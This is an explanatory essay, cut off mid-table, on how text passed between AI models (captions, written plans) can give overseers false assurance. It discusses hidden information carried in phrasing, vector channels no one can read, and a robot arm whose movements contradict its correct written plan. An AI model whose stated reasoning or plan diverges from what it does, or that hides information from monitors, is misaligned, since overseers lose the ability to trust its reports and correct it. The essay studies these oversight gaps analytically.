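# Readable but incomplete text between AI models, and the false assurance it can give overseers

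## Text passed between two models, and what an overseer reads it for

Many AI systems combine several models or run one model in stages, and the parts often pass each other ordinary text. For example, one model describes a photograph, and a second answers questions from the description. A robot's controller writes "pick up the red cup" and then generates the arm's movements. Text passed from one model or stage to a later one is *interface text*. The part that writes it is the *upstream model*, and the part that receives it and then answers or acts is the *downstream model*.

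People can read interface text too, so it can also be used for oversight. An *overseer*, meaning a person or a monitoring model that checks whether the system is acting acceptably, can read the description or the plan to judge why the system acted as it did. That judgment may be right, but the text may have left out something that mattered, contained a mistake, or had little to do with the action that followed. In those cases the overseer has *false assurance*, which is more confidence than the text justifies. Which of these faults can occur depends a lot on how the builder connected the parts.

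### Joining a vision encoder to a language model

A language model turns each word or piece of a word (a *token*) into a long list of numbers, a vector, and works only with vectors from then on. A vision encoder does something similar for images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains a common design in which the encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 pixels by 16, and turns each square into a vector. A language model that learned only from text can't use these vectors directly, so developers have to connect the encoder to the language model. A model that takes images and text and produces text is a *vision-language model* (VLM).

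One way to connect two models is a *continuous adapter*, a trained connection that passes vectors from one to the other. Typically, a small network converts each image vector into the format of the language model's own token vectors, which are then placed in front of the question as if they were words. The adapter can be much smaller than the models it connects. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) froze a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters and a text-only language model of 743 billion, GLM-5.2, and trained only the 50 million parameters in between. Most current vision-language models, they note, are made by training the encoder and the language model together. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures, the combined system scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them.

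This bridge carries vectors, not words. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector at the language model's input and found a cosine similarity of 0.02, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. They needed special tools to find out what the image vectors carried, and the tools gave different results. For a picture of a dog on grass, a "logit lens", which matches the vectors inside the model against its output vocabulary, gave "grass" for the whole picture in the early layers, and "dog" became the top match for the dog's squares only in the middle layers. A "Jacobian lens", which also allows for what the remaining layers will do to a vector, gave "dog" for those squares from layer 12. The researchers have good reasons for preferring the Jacobian lens, but an overseer who wants to know what the language model got from the picture first has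 to decide which tool to trust.

The other kind of bridge is a caption, in which an upstream VLM describes the image and a text-only language model works from the description. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired a small VLM, the "perceiver", with the text-only model DeepSeek-R1, the "reasoner", and let them exchange messages for up to five turns. The pair scored 57.2% on MMMU-Pro, while DeepSeek-R1 alone, given only the text of the questions, scored 36.8%. This result isn't directly comparable with the adapter's because the two used different language models, but captions are clearly workable. A design is a *text bottleneck* when information about the input reaches the downstream model only through text.

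### Why builders and overseers like captions

The builder's reasons are mostly practical. Huang and colleagues point out that the large language model needs no retraining, and that a builder can replace either model when a better one appears. Faults are also easier to find. *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an experiment in which VLMs wrote captions and a text-only model reasoned from them. Because the text-only model never saw the picture, any misreading of the picture had to be in the caption, where anyone could look for it.

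In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) go further and make readability the point of their image classifier's design. A frozen model writes several captions for each image (usually five), a filter removes the class names, and a text classifier that "never observes pixels" uses the remaining text to pick a label. Someone who doubts the label can edit a caption and see whether the label changes.

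Text appeals to overseers because people can read it immediately. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which presents a framework for agents that exchange vectors, acknowledges this as natural language's one decisive advantage and says it matters for debugging, alignment auditing and safety review. It also says vectors carry 1,000 to 10,000 times as much information per step, which gives builders a reason to give up text, and some have. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that some multi-agent systems now pass each other their internal caches of numbers instead, and that a third party can no longer follow the exchange.

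So there's a real case for keeping the text. What a reader learns from it is another matter.

### Five properties that readers run together

Suppose a delivery robot is about to enter a shop aisle with a person standing in it and a spill on the floor. An overseer who calls the robot's interface text "transparent" could mean any of five properties. In each example below, one property holds and the others fail, with one exception.

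- Text is *legible* if a human reader can understand it. "The aisle is empty" is legible, although it is false and the robot in fact stopped because its camera picked up the person.
- Text is *accurate* if its claims are true of the thing it describes. A note in a code that the overseer can't read, correctly recording the spill and nothing else, is accurate, even if the robot stopped for the person on the evidence of its camera alone.
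- Text is *complete for the scene* if it contains everything in the input that matters to the task. A coded note might list the person, the spill and a ladder that doesn't exist. It covers all that matters, yet the robot may have turned because of the colour of the floor tiles.
- Text is *complete for the decision* if it contains everything about the input that the downstream decision used. A robot stuck on "stop" used nothing, so any string will do, including gibberish.
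- Text is *faithful* if the decision depends on its content, in the sense in which a human reader takes the words. A robot that sets off because of the false caption "The aisle is empty", at a speed it took from a camera image of the floor, had a faithful caption.

The exception is that faithful text must be legible, because words that nobody can read have no ordinary meaning for the decision to depend on.

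Researchers make these distinctions in slightly different ways. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the reasoning a model writes before its answer from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on "coverage", meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a user would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning in a foreign language can get full marks for coverage, while a clear text can score poorly because it skips half the steps. Coverage is close to completeness for the decision, but a text may contain enough reasoning to reach an answer that the model reached some other way. Emmons and colleagues don't score faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to measure it directly.

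*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes the confused use of "faithful". Some researchers use the word for output that is true to the input, which is accuracy, and others for reasoning that is true to the model's own decision process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. That seems right, because a garbled caption at least puts its reader on guard.

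Whether a description of a scene is complete depends on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Can Text Replace Vision?* with a diagram in which arrows run from D to A and from D to B. A transcription can list every node, pass every format check and still lack the arrow from D to B. That omission doesn't matter for many questions, but it leaves a downstream model without the information to answer "Which nodes directly follow D?", however well it reasons. The captioner often has to write before anyone has asked the question. In an example from *RAVEN* (2026), a paper on robot memory, a robot that files a view of some chicken under "meat in a refrigerator" may then fail to find it when somebody asks for chicken thighs. Measured losses in captions can be large, but even a small loss is serious if it removes a detail the task requires.

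### With and without a side input

Write X for the input (the scene), T for the interface text and A for the action or answer. The *text-only layout* is a plain chain:

X → T → A

Whatever A reflects about the scene has come through T. In the *side-input layout* the chain is still there, but a second arrow runs into A from something else, S:

X → T → A, and also S → A

A *side input* is anything the downstream model receives other than the interface text, such as the image itself or a vehicle's speed. Cagliyan and colleagues built the text-only layout and contrasted it with XBM, an earlier design whose classifier receives image vectors alongside the written explanation. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes images and instructions and produces movements, sometimes writes a plan first. Even if the plan looks sensible, this is also a side-input layout if the image stays available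 while the model produces the movements.

In *Be My Eyes*, Huang and colleagues correctly describe the perceiver's messages as the reasoner's "sole communication channel" to the picture. But the perceiver, which has the picture, gives the final answer, so the text bottleneck applies only to the reasoner and not to the system as a whole. Questions can also be side inputs. For example, "Why is the man lying on the floor?" gives a text-only model a fact about the picture that the caption may have omitted.

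The difference between the layouts has an exact form. *Mutual information*, written I(T;X), measures how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X, in bits; the answer to a yes/no question with even odds is worth one bit. For the text-only layout the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(A;X) ≤ I(T;X)

The theorem means that the action can't reflect more information about the scene than the text contained. In *Lecture 4* of a Duke University course on information theory, Xie summarizes it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." A downstream model may be very capable and know a lot about shops in general, but it can't recover a fact about this aisle that the text gave it no evidence for.

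The proof is short, and it shows where a side input does the damage. Expand the information that T and A together carry about X in two ways:

I(X;T,A) = I(X;A) + I(X;T|A) = I(X;T) + I(X;A|T)

The bar means "given". In the text-only layout the last term is zero, because once T is fixed the scene has no further influence on the action. Since I(X;T|A) can't be negative, the inequality follows. This holds even if the downstream model makes random choices, as long as those choices are independent of the scene.

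Adding the camera lets the scene influence the action through S even when T is fixed, so the last term needn't be zero and the proof fails. A weaker bound still holds, I(A;X) ≤ I(T,S;X), which counts the text and side input together. The right-hand side is never smaller than I(T;X), a rule that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* summarizes as "More data ⇒ More info". If S is the image itself, the right-hand side is all the information in the image, and the bound doesn't limit what the action can reflect beyond the text.

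Researchers invoke the data-processing inequality even for models that keep the image. In *MIRL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a VLM that describes a picture, then reasons, then answers, with the picture in its input throughout. They write that the description limits the information available to the answer "by analogy" to the inequality. The qualification is needed because the model can still draw on the picture when it answers. The analogy has predictive value, since answers on their benchmarks were right more often when the description depended more strongly on the image, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.94. That may be enough for deciding which descriptions to spend computing time on. But an overseer needs to know whether the answer drew on something in the picture that the description lacks, and a correlation can't rule that out.

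### The person and the spill

If the two facts in the shop aisle example, whether there is a person and whether there is a spill, are independent and each has even odds, the scene contains 2 bits of information. The captioner truthfully reports only whether there is a person, so the caption carries 1 bit. One robot receives only the caption, while another also receives a camera feed.

| Person | Spill | Caption | Robot with caption only | Robot with caption and camera |
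|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | "Nobody is in the aisle" | Drives on | Drives on |
| No | Yes | "Nobody is in the aisle" | Drives on | Steers round the spill |
| Yes | No | "A person is in the aisle" | Stops | Stops |
| Yes | Yes | "A person is in the aisle" | Stops | Stops |

The caption-only robot has two equally likely actions, which carry 1 bit of information about the scene, the most the inequality allows. However well it reasons, it can't react to the spill, so half the times it drives on, there is liquid under its wheels.

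The robot with the camera drives on a quarter of the time, steers round a quarter of the time and stops the other half. The scene fully determines these actions, so they reflect ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits, half a bit more than the caption carried. In the top two rows, an overseer with only the log would see identical captions, both legible and true, even though the robot's actions differ. The extra half bit is benign here because everyone wants the robot to avoid the spill, but the log would look the same if the robot had swerved because of the colour of somebody's coat.

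A strict text bottleneck therefore has some value. An overseer who has checked that the layout is text-only knows that the caption contains all the information from the image that could have affected the robot's decision.

The information passes through the string, though, and not necessarily through its meaning. Suppose the captioner wrote "Nobody is in the aisle" when the floor was dry and "There is nobody in the aisle" when it was wet. When the aisle is empty of people, the text would then carry 2 bits, but a reader would take in only one fact, and a downstream model could learn to use the difference in wording. The inequality would still hold, because it covers all the information in the string. Cagliyan and colleagues guard against part of this by freezing the captioner, so that the classifier's training can't shape the captions. They call the result "leakage-free" by construction, which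 is true of pixels but less obviously true of phrasing, which a trained text classifier can exploit.

The bottleneck also doesn't reveal what the captioner left out. "Nobody is in the aisle" reads the same whether the floor is wet or dry, so an overseer can't tell from the words that the captioner skipped the floor. The robot's assumptions are missing from the text too. Driving at full speed makes sense only if an unmentioned floor is dry, and that default is somewhere in the downstream model. Another model might treat every unmentioned floor as wet and drive slowly on the same caption. The overseer has to look at the aisle to find the omission, and somebody has to change the caption and watch what the robot does to find the default.

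## A language model that knows an image only through its caption

Researchers have built systems like the hypothetical caption-only robot in the shop aisle and measured what the captions lose. In one, Be My Eyes, Huang and colleagues paired a perceiver with a text-only reasoner.

### The perceiver and the reasoner

At the start, only the perceiver has the picture, the question and the answer options. It is told that an "expert" can see none of these, so it should state the question and options exactly and describe the picture in detail. The conversation opens with a standard request for this in the expert's name. The reasoner then works on the problem from the perceiver's reply and can ask about anything missing or unclear in the description. When the turns run out, the perceiver gets a final prompt to write down the letter of the answer.

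Huang and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks. MMMU-Pro was developed from MMMU, and MathVista and MathVision contain mathematical problems with diagrams or charts. They used both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o as reasoners. GPT-4o can process images, but in this role it received only text. The perceiver in the table is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
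|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiver alone, before extra training | 54.0 | 39.8 | 65.1 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, question text only | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the perceiver | 67.4 | 57.2 | 72.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o, question text only | 48.9 | 29.4 | 30.9 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4o without images, with the perceiver | 64.6 | 49.9 | 68.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o with the images | 68.3 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 36.4 |

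DeepSeek-R1 with its perceiver beat GPT-4o with the images on three of the four benchmarks, but that result reflects both the value of the descriptions and the difference between the two language models. The last two rows are more useful here because GPT-4o appears in both. When it worked from descriptions, it scored between 3.6 and 6.8 points lower on three benchmarks and 2.7 points higher on MathVista. The comparison still isn't clean, since the perceiver had extra training for its role and also wrote the final answer. But the loss looks modest when the captioner is given the question before it writes.

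The follow-up questions made little difference. When Huang and colleagues made the reasoner answer after only one description, accuracy with GPT-4o as the reasoner fell by between 0.6 and 1.8 points. These scores could mean that the first description usually contained what the reasoner needed, or that the reasoner often failed to notice what was missing and so had nothing to ask.

They also sorted the MMMU-Pro questions by which set-ups got them right. On more than half of the questions, the set-ups were either all right or all wrong. The next largest group was questions that the pair got right but the perceiver alone would have got wrong. The third group, almost as large, was questions that GPT-4o got right from the picture but wrong from the conversation. They attributed these failures mostly to errors in perception or communication.

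### What captions leave out

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy is lost when the captioner doesn't know the questions in advance. A VLM captioned an image, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. The researchers then compared Qwen's accuracy with the VLM's when the VLM answered the same questions with the image.

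The benchmark has 657 images and 33,027 questions, about 50 per image, in four domains: everyday photographs (158 images), documents (178), shopping pages (121) and "embodied AI" (200), meaning views like those from a robot or head-mounted camera. For each domain, GPT-5 drafted a list of the kinds of information that a later task might need, and human experts revised it. Three OpenAI models then wrote questions for each kind. To remove questions that general knowledge could answer, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B try each one ten times without the image or caption, and discarded those it got right more often than a threshold just above chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the rest against the images, and people repaired or discarded any that the two models disputed. GPT-5's accuracy of nearly 98% with the images is partly a result of its having helped choose the questions.

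Every question except the yes/no ones has an extra option, "Cannot answer from the caption." A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. If K is the number of real options, choosing "cannot answer" scores

1/K + 0.05

With four options that is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that blind guessing would earn on average. So a caption loses fewer points for omitting a fact than for leading the reader to a wrong answer. That seems sensible, but it means a nearly useless caption still scores about a third. Working from Mistral Small's captions of the embodied images, Qwen2.5-72B chose "cannot answer" 96.5% of the time and was right on only 6.3% of questions, yet those captions scored 33.8. Plain accuracy is therefore a better guide to how much a caption conveys.

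Yang and colleagues report losses of 9.2–16.4% for strong proprietary models and 11–32.4% for open ones. Their tables show that these are percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the four domains, not shares of the original accuracy. GPT-5, for example, scored about 98% with the image and about 89% with its caption. The table gives the loss in points for each domain.

| Captioner | Photographs | Documents | Shopping | Embodied | Average |
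|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 14.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

Two of the paper's headline claims are stronger than its tables support. It reports an embodied loss of more than 40% for open models, but only LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a small model, lost that much, falling from about 90% to 48%. The other six lost between 13.8 and 29.1 points. The introduction also states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which score nearly the same with the image, can differ by up to 32% on captions. In the detailed results, that pair is 17.2 points apart. The 32-point difference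 is between LLaVA-OneVision-7B and GPT-5, which were already about 9 points apart with the images.

These two models scored within 1.1 points of each other when given the picture, so a builder who chose a captioner by ordinary image benchmarks would not have known that one wrote much less useful captions. Some of each loss may come from Qwen2.5-72B, the model that read the captions, misreading good ones. All the captioners date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may lose less.

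Captions convey the gist of a scene much better than its details. Averaged over all the captioners, captions scored 82.5 on questions about the activity in an embodied scene but 65.3 on questions about the objects' properties, such as shape, state and orientation. The reader declined to answer more than a third of the object questions. Every caption supported a right answer about whether a photograph contained a street sign, but none supported one about whether the canopy over a scooter was open or closed. Captioners tend to skip the kind of detail a robot needs to pick something up.

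### Longer captions

Yang and colleagues gave every captioner four instructions. "Short", a request for a very short caption, produced 22 words on average. "Simple", a request for a detailed description, averaged 356 words, and "Long", a request for a very long and comprehensive one, averaged 510. "Taxonomy-Hinted", a list of the kinds of information in the benchmark with a request to describe the image under each that applied, averaged 650.

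Simple captions raised accuracy by about 34 points over Short ones. The roughly 150 extra words in Long captions added about a third of a point. The Taxonomy-Hinted captions, the longest of all, did worse than the Long ones in 23 of the 25 broad categories, by 10.8 points on average. With GPT-5's captions of documents, the share of questions the reader declined to answer rose from 3.1% to 24.1%.

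According to Yang and colleagues, the models copied the format of the list and filled in each heading with a phrase that mentioned the topic but described little. This should worry an overseer, because a caption with an entry under every heading looks thorough. A safety team might well ask for such a template to get complete captions, and receive ones that look more complete but contain less information.

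The loss of detail does the most harm when the caption is the only remaining record of the scene. The robot that recorded chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator" may have seen them clearly, but by the time somebody asks for them it has moved on, and the language model can't get more detail from the model that wrote the caption. *RAVEN* proposes storing a vector for each camera frame, along with the frame itself and where and when the robot took it. In tests in simulated buildings, where both systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer, this memory answered 80.5% of 157 questions, compared with 55.0% for ReMEmbR, an earlier system that stores captions.

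That result comes from the designers of the winning system. Their system uses vectors to find the right moment but then gives the answering model the original pictures, so the result isn't quite a comparison of vectors with words. It mainly supports keeping the pictures, which an overseer could also look at.

### Words and vectors on the same task

*Latent-Lens* (Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris, 2026) compared interface text with a continuous adapter, using the same two models for both. SmolVLM, a VLM with 256 million parameters, receives an image and a question. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a text-only model with 500 million parameters, has to answer the question.

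In the text version, SmolVLM writes a reply, which goes above the question in the language model's prompt. In the vector version, SmolVLM writes nothing, and three vectors that no person can read take the place of the reply. To produce them, the adapter takes SmolVLM's internal vectors at the last position of its input and averages them separately over the early, middle and late thirds of SmolVLM's layers. It then uses a small trained network to convert the three averages into the language model's format. In both versions, the language model also learns the task through LoRA, a small trained add-on that adjusts an otherwise frozen model.

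The two benchmarks are CLEVR, which has questions about the counts, attributes and positions of simple shapes in computer-generated scenes, and GQA, which has questions about real photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation over three runs where available. In every row, the language model was trained with LoRA.

| What the language model receives besides the question | CLEVR | GQA |
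|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4 ± 0.2 | 46.2 ± 1.3 |
| SmolVLM's short reply | 58.3 ± 5.7 | 61.8 ± 1.0 |
| One or two sentences of evidence from SmolVLM | 69.5 | 58.2 |
| Three vectors | 81.0 ± 7.9 | 65.4 ± 5.4 |

Vectors beat text by 22.7 points on CLEVR and 3.6 on GQA. The GQA difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it shows little. The CLEVR difference is large, but the text was hardly a caption. SmolVLM was prompted to answer "with a single word or short phrase", and its messages averaged 1.0 words on CLEVR and 1.1 on GQA. When the question was how many objects a scene contained, the language model received only "7.", which was SmolVLM's answer rather than a description of the scene. On CLEVR the text version did about as well as SmolVLM answering alone, which scored 58.6%. By the data-processing inequality, no reader could have recovered the layout of a scene from one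 word.

Shahdloo and colleagues then asked SmolVLM for one or two sentences of relevant visual evidence, without the answer. Accuracy on CLEVR rose to 69.5%, which closes about half the gap, so a good part of the apparent loss from using text came from using only one word. On GQA, accuracy fell to 58.2%, so more words from a small captioner are not always better. In a separate captioning task, where SmolVLM wrote about 40 words per image, the researchers found that it routinely invented details such as the number on a player's jersey.

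The vectors had two other advantages. First, the vector version had 1.6 million trained parameters, including the network that converts the vectors, while the text version had only the LoRA's 0.3 million, and nobody trained SmolVLM to write better messages. Shahdloo and colleagues describe the comparison as being "at the same parameter budget", which is true of the LoRA but not of the whole system. Second, SmolVLM had already processed the question, so its vectors could contain a partial answer as well as a record of the scene. A simple classifier given only the average from the late layers picked the right CLEVR answer 70.1% of the time, more often than SmolVLM's written replies were right.

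I think this experiment shows only that three trained vectors carried more useful information than either one word or two sentences from a very small captioner. The losses that Yang and colleagues measured are better evidence on how the vectors would compare with several hundred words from a strong captioner. Shahdloo and colleagues acknowledge that their vector messages are harder to inspect and audit than text.

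### Right answers that the caption did not supply

The most important row for an overseer is the one for the language model that received no image, caption or vector. It got 42.4% of the CLEVR questions right, up from 1.5% before training. It can't have learned anything about the test pictures, so it must have learned which answers are common for which kinds of question. If the model that received SmolVLM's short replies also got right every question this model did, nearly three-quarters of its correct answers needed no message.

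A language model fills gaps in this way because it produces the most probable answer given its input. When the caption answers the question, it largely determines which answer is most probable. Otherwise the model still gives an answer, based on the wording of the question, the other answer options, general knowledge and habits from training, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it came from the caption.

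In one of the GQA examples that Shahdloo and colleagues print, the question was what a tree stood in front of, and the right answer was a lamp. SmolVLM answered "Tree." The language model, given that message, answered "fence post", and so did the trained model that had received no message. In the counting example, SmolVLM's message was "7.", the true count was 8, and the trained language model answered "8". It may have been lucky, or it may have learned that SmolVLM tends to count too low. Either way, somebody who read the message would have expected the wrong answer.

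Answer options make guessing even easier. In early tests with multiple-choice questions and randomly chosen wrong options, the language model reached 96% on GQA without an image because it could rule out the implausible options. Shahdloo and colleagues dropped the format for that reason. The results for Be My Eyes need the same caution. On MathVision, DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.6% from the question text alone and 48.5% with the perceiver's help, so the descriptions may have contributed little to most of its correct answers.

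Gap-filling can also be good reasoning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the task was to identify a plant in a botanical drawing. The perceiver described long, narrow leaves like blades of grass and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. Working from this text, GPT-4o judged that the leaves and flowers fitted both grasses and sedges, and chose sedges because they often grow in wet places. The choice between the two was correct, but it depended on the perceiver's guess about the habitat and on general knowledge of sedges. GPT-4o explained its choice, so an overseer could see how weak the evidence was. If it had given only the answer letter, "G", the answer would have looked like a successful identification from the picture.

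The blind test in CaptionQA removes many questions of this kind, so its results depend more on the captions themselves. It can't remove them all, because a model that reads about a kitchen in a caption can guess there is a refrigerator even if the caption never mentions one. Yang and colleagues accept this and treat the caption and its reader as a single black box, arguing that practitioners care whether the final decision is right. That's reasonable for a builder who wants a working product, but an overseer who wants to know why the system decided as it did has to examine the caption and the reader separately.

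### Training the captioner on the reader's success

A developer can also train the captioner based on whether the downstream model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the perceiver and the reasoner in up to eight conversations per question, and kept a conversation that ended in the correct answer. They then trained the small perceiver to imitate the perceiver's side of 12,145 such conversations.

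With GPT-4o as the reasoner, this training raised the pair's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points on the four benchmarks. The perceiver answering alone gained 2.6 points on MathVista and less than a point, or nothing, on the others. Huang and colleagues conclude that the perceiver had mainly learned to collaborate. It could have learned to describe pictures more usefully, but part of the pair's gain may have come from the perceiver keeping to its role, since untrained perceivers sometimes strayed from theirs and confused the exchange.

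The researchers also discarded any question for which none of the eight conversations reached the right answer. They note that this typically happened when the picture was too complex or abstract to put into words. So the perceiver got no practice with such pictures, which are the ones where an overseer would most want it to report the difficulty.

Other researchers reward a caption directly for the answers it makes possible. Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, argue that a single reward of this kind gives the captioner too little information about which facts it got wrong or omitted. In their method, one model instead writes a checklist of criteria for each image, using the image, some reference captions and a sample of the captioner's attempts. A judge that doesn't see the image marks each caption against the checklist, and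 the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the caption meets. Ji and colleagues report that their captioner had the highest average score of those they compared when a reader answered questions from the captions, even though the reader's answers played no part in the reward.

They also give an example of how a checklist can fail. A web page showed car listings in four columns, but the caption described a grid with two. The judge passed the caption because the relevant criterion asked only whether it mentioned a grid of cars. Training on a reader's answers has the same limit. It improves captions on the facts the questions cover, but a captioner can omit or misstate everything else without penalty.

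### What the overseer of this pipeline can read

The log of a Be My Eyes conversation contains the question, the options, every description and every request for more detail. This is much more than an overseer of a continuous adapter gets. The requests may be the most useful part because each one points to a gap the reasoner detected, but they don't reveal the gaps it filled without requesting more detail.

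The last step is also partly hidden, because the perceiver still has the picture when it writes the final letter. The overseer can at least see in the log when the letter contradicts the reasoner's conclusion, but when the two agree, the overseer can't tell whether the perceiver followed the reasoner or relied on something in the picture that neither had mentioned. The single-description version avoids this problem because the reasoner gives the answer. It scores less than two points lower on every benchmark, which looks like a good trade for a system that needs oversight.

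A "cannot answer" option would expose some of the gaps too. Qwen2.5-72B chose it 92.6% of the time when Yang and colleagues gave it no caption, so it can decline when it has no evidence. It did so less reliably when a detailed caption omitted the relevant fact or got it wrong. With GPT-5's Long captions of embodied scenes, it declined only 1.6% of questions and answered nearly a fifth incorrectly. With GPT-5's somewhat shorter Simple captions, it declined 9.1% and was right more often. The other strong captioners don't show this pattern, so it may be a quirk, but it is a reason not to treat the fact that a model answered as evidence that the caption contained the answer.

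An easy check is to hide the caption and ask the question again. In the tree example, the model would still have answered "fence post", and the overseer would have known that the caption had probably contributed nothing. A changed answer would show that the caption mattered, though not that it was true.

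## A robot arm that writes the right plan and carries out another

Some robots can write a correct plan and still make the wrong movement, unlike a downstream model that goes wrong because it was given a wrong or incomplete caption. These robots run on a *reasoning VLA*, a vision-language-action model that writes what it will do next before acting. The same model is both upstream and downstream, with camera images as a side input when it moves.

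### Writing a step, then moving

*OneTwoVLA* (Lin, Nai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that switches between writing and moving by producing one of two markers. After the writing marker, it updates its text using the instruction, its previous text, and the camera images from both the present and the last time it wrote. After the movement marker, it also receives the arm's position and produces a short burst of movements. It moves most of the time and writes only at key moments, such as when a subtask ends or after an error.

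Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, used this recipe to retrain π0, an existing VLA that writes no text. Their version writes the whole plan, the steps completed so far, and the next step, such as "now I need to pick up the soup". The arm then moves until the model produces the writing marker again. To get training text, they had Gemini split demonstration videos into steps and describe each in a sentence, then checked the results by hand.

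Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = ½ L(text) + ½ L(action)

L(text) = −log p(written step | image, previous step, instruction)

L(action) = −Σ log p(movement | image, written step, instruction)

The first loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the demonstration's sentence, and the second when it gives a high probability to the demonstrated movement. In place of the second loss, the researchers used flow matching, which trains the model to turn random noise into the demonstrated movement. Neither loss compares the model's own sentence with what its own movements would achieve.

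The second loss does include the written step as an input, so the model can learn to use it. But if the image and instruction are enough to predict the demonstrated movement, the model can do well without the words. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, in a robot that planned with target positions instead of text. Erasing the targets had little effect on the robot's success.

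Writing a plan is also easier to learn than carrying it out. The model starts from a VLM that has already seen a great deal of text, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little extra data was enough for planning but not for control. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, by another team (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026), points out that one written step covers many bursts of movement, so it gives only weak guidance about the movement needed at any instant.

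### Correct plans and failed movements

After training on demonstrations of ten long tasks, Wu and colleagues' model wrote correct plans for those tasks 100% of the time, but the arm completed the tasks in 92% of attempts. When the task was to put two moka pots on a stove, the arm succeeded in only 66% of attempts, even though the plans were correct.

The soup example comes from a less familiar task, putting the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The model wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. The training demonstrations included putting cream cheese and butter in a basket, so the arm may have repeated a movement from training. For an overseer, this is worse than dropping the soup, because the arm pursued a different goal rather than attempting the approved step and failing. The success rates don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

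Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *WatchAct*, where they gave four robot models plans known to be correct. The best model, π0.5, completed 21.5% of the simulated tasks. It completed 47.1% of tasks like those in its training and 10.6% of unfamiliar ones. On a real arm, the corresponding rates were 44% and 8%, from 25 trials each. The test was strict because the robot received each command for a fixed time and then had to move on.

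*Auriga Technical Report* (2026), from the company StellarEdge AI, compares GPT-6 Astra's performance in a simulator with and without a robot arm. Astra chose which objects to move and where. It succeeded in 76.2% of 210 episodes when the software moved the objects directly, and in 22.5% when Astra had to drive an arm through the benchmark's standard controls. Astra ran at a higher reasoning effort in the first test, which may explain part of the gap. But the arm often missed a grasp by a few millimetres or hit the rim of a container, and more thought about the plan wouldn't obviously fix those errors.

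### Trying the movement in a simulator first

To fix this, Wu and colleagues check the model's movements before the robot makes them, rather than retraining the model. They call the three stages of this check "hypothesize, predict, and verify".

After the model writes a new step, it generates ten candidate movement sequences. Since each starts from different random noise, one may reach for the soup and another for the cream cheese. Each candidate continues until the model produces the writing marker, so it covers the whole step.

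Ten copies of a simulator carry out the candidates while the model is still generating them, because each new burst of movements depends on what the camera would show after the previous one.

GPT-4o then judges, yes or no, whether the simulated result achieves the step. It receives an image from the start of the task, two images of the result (one from the main camera and one from the wrist camera) and the sentence describing the step. The robot executes the first candidate that passes.

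If each candidate independently has probability p of being right, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This is 97% with p = 0.3 but only about 10% with p = 0.01. So the method can help an arm that is sometimes right much more than one that almost never is.

### Results by task

Wu and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, with 50 trials per task. The smallest training set contained demonstrations of the ten familiar tasks, the medium one added more basket tasks, and the largest covered 100 tasks. They compared four systems: plain π0; π0 with V-GPS, an earlier method that uses a trained scoring network to pick among candidate movements; the plan-writing model; and the plan-writing model with the check. The table shows their average success rates (%).

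| Test | Training set | π0 | π0 with V-GPS | Plan, no check | Plan with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | Smallest | 85 | 90 | 92 | 96 |
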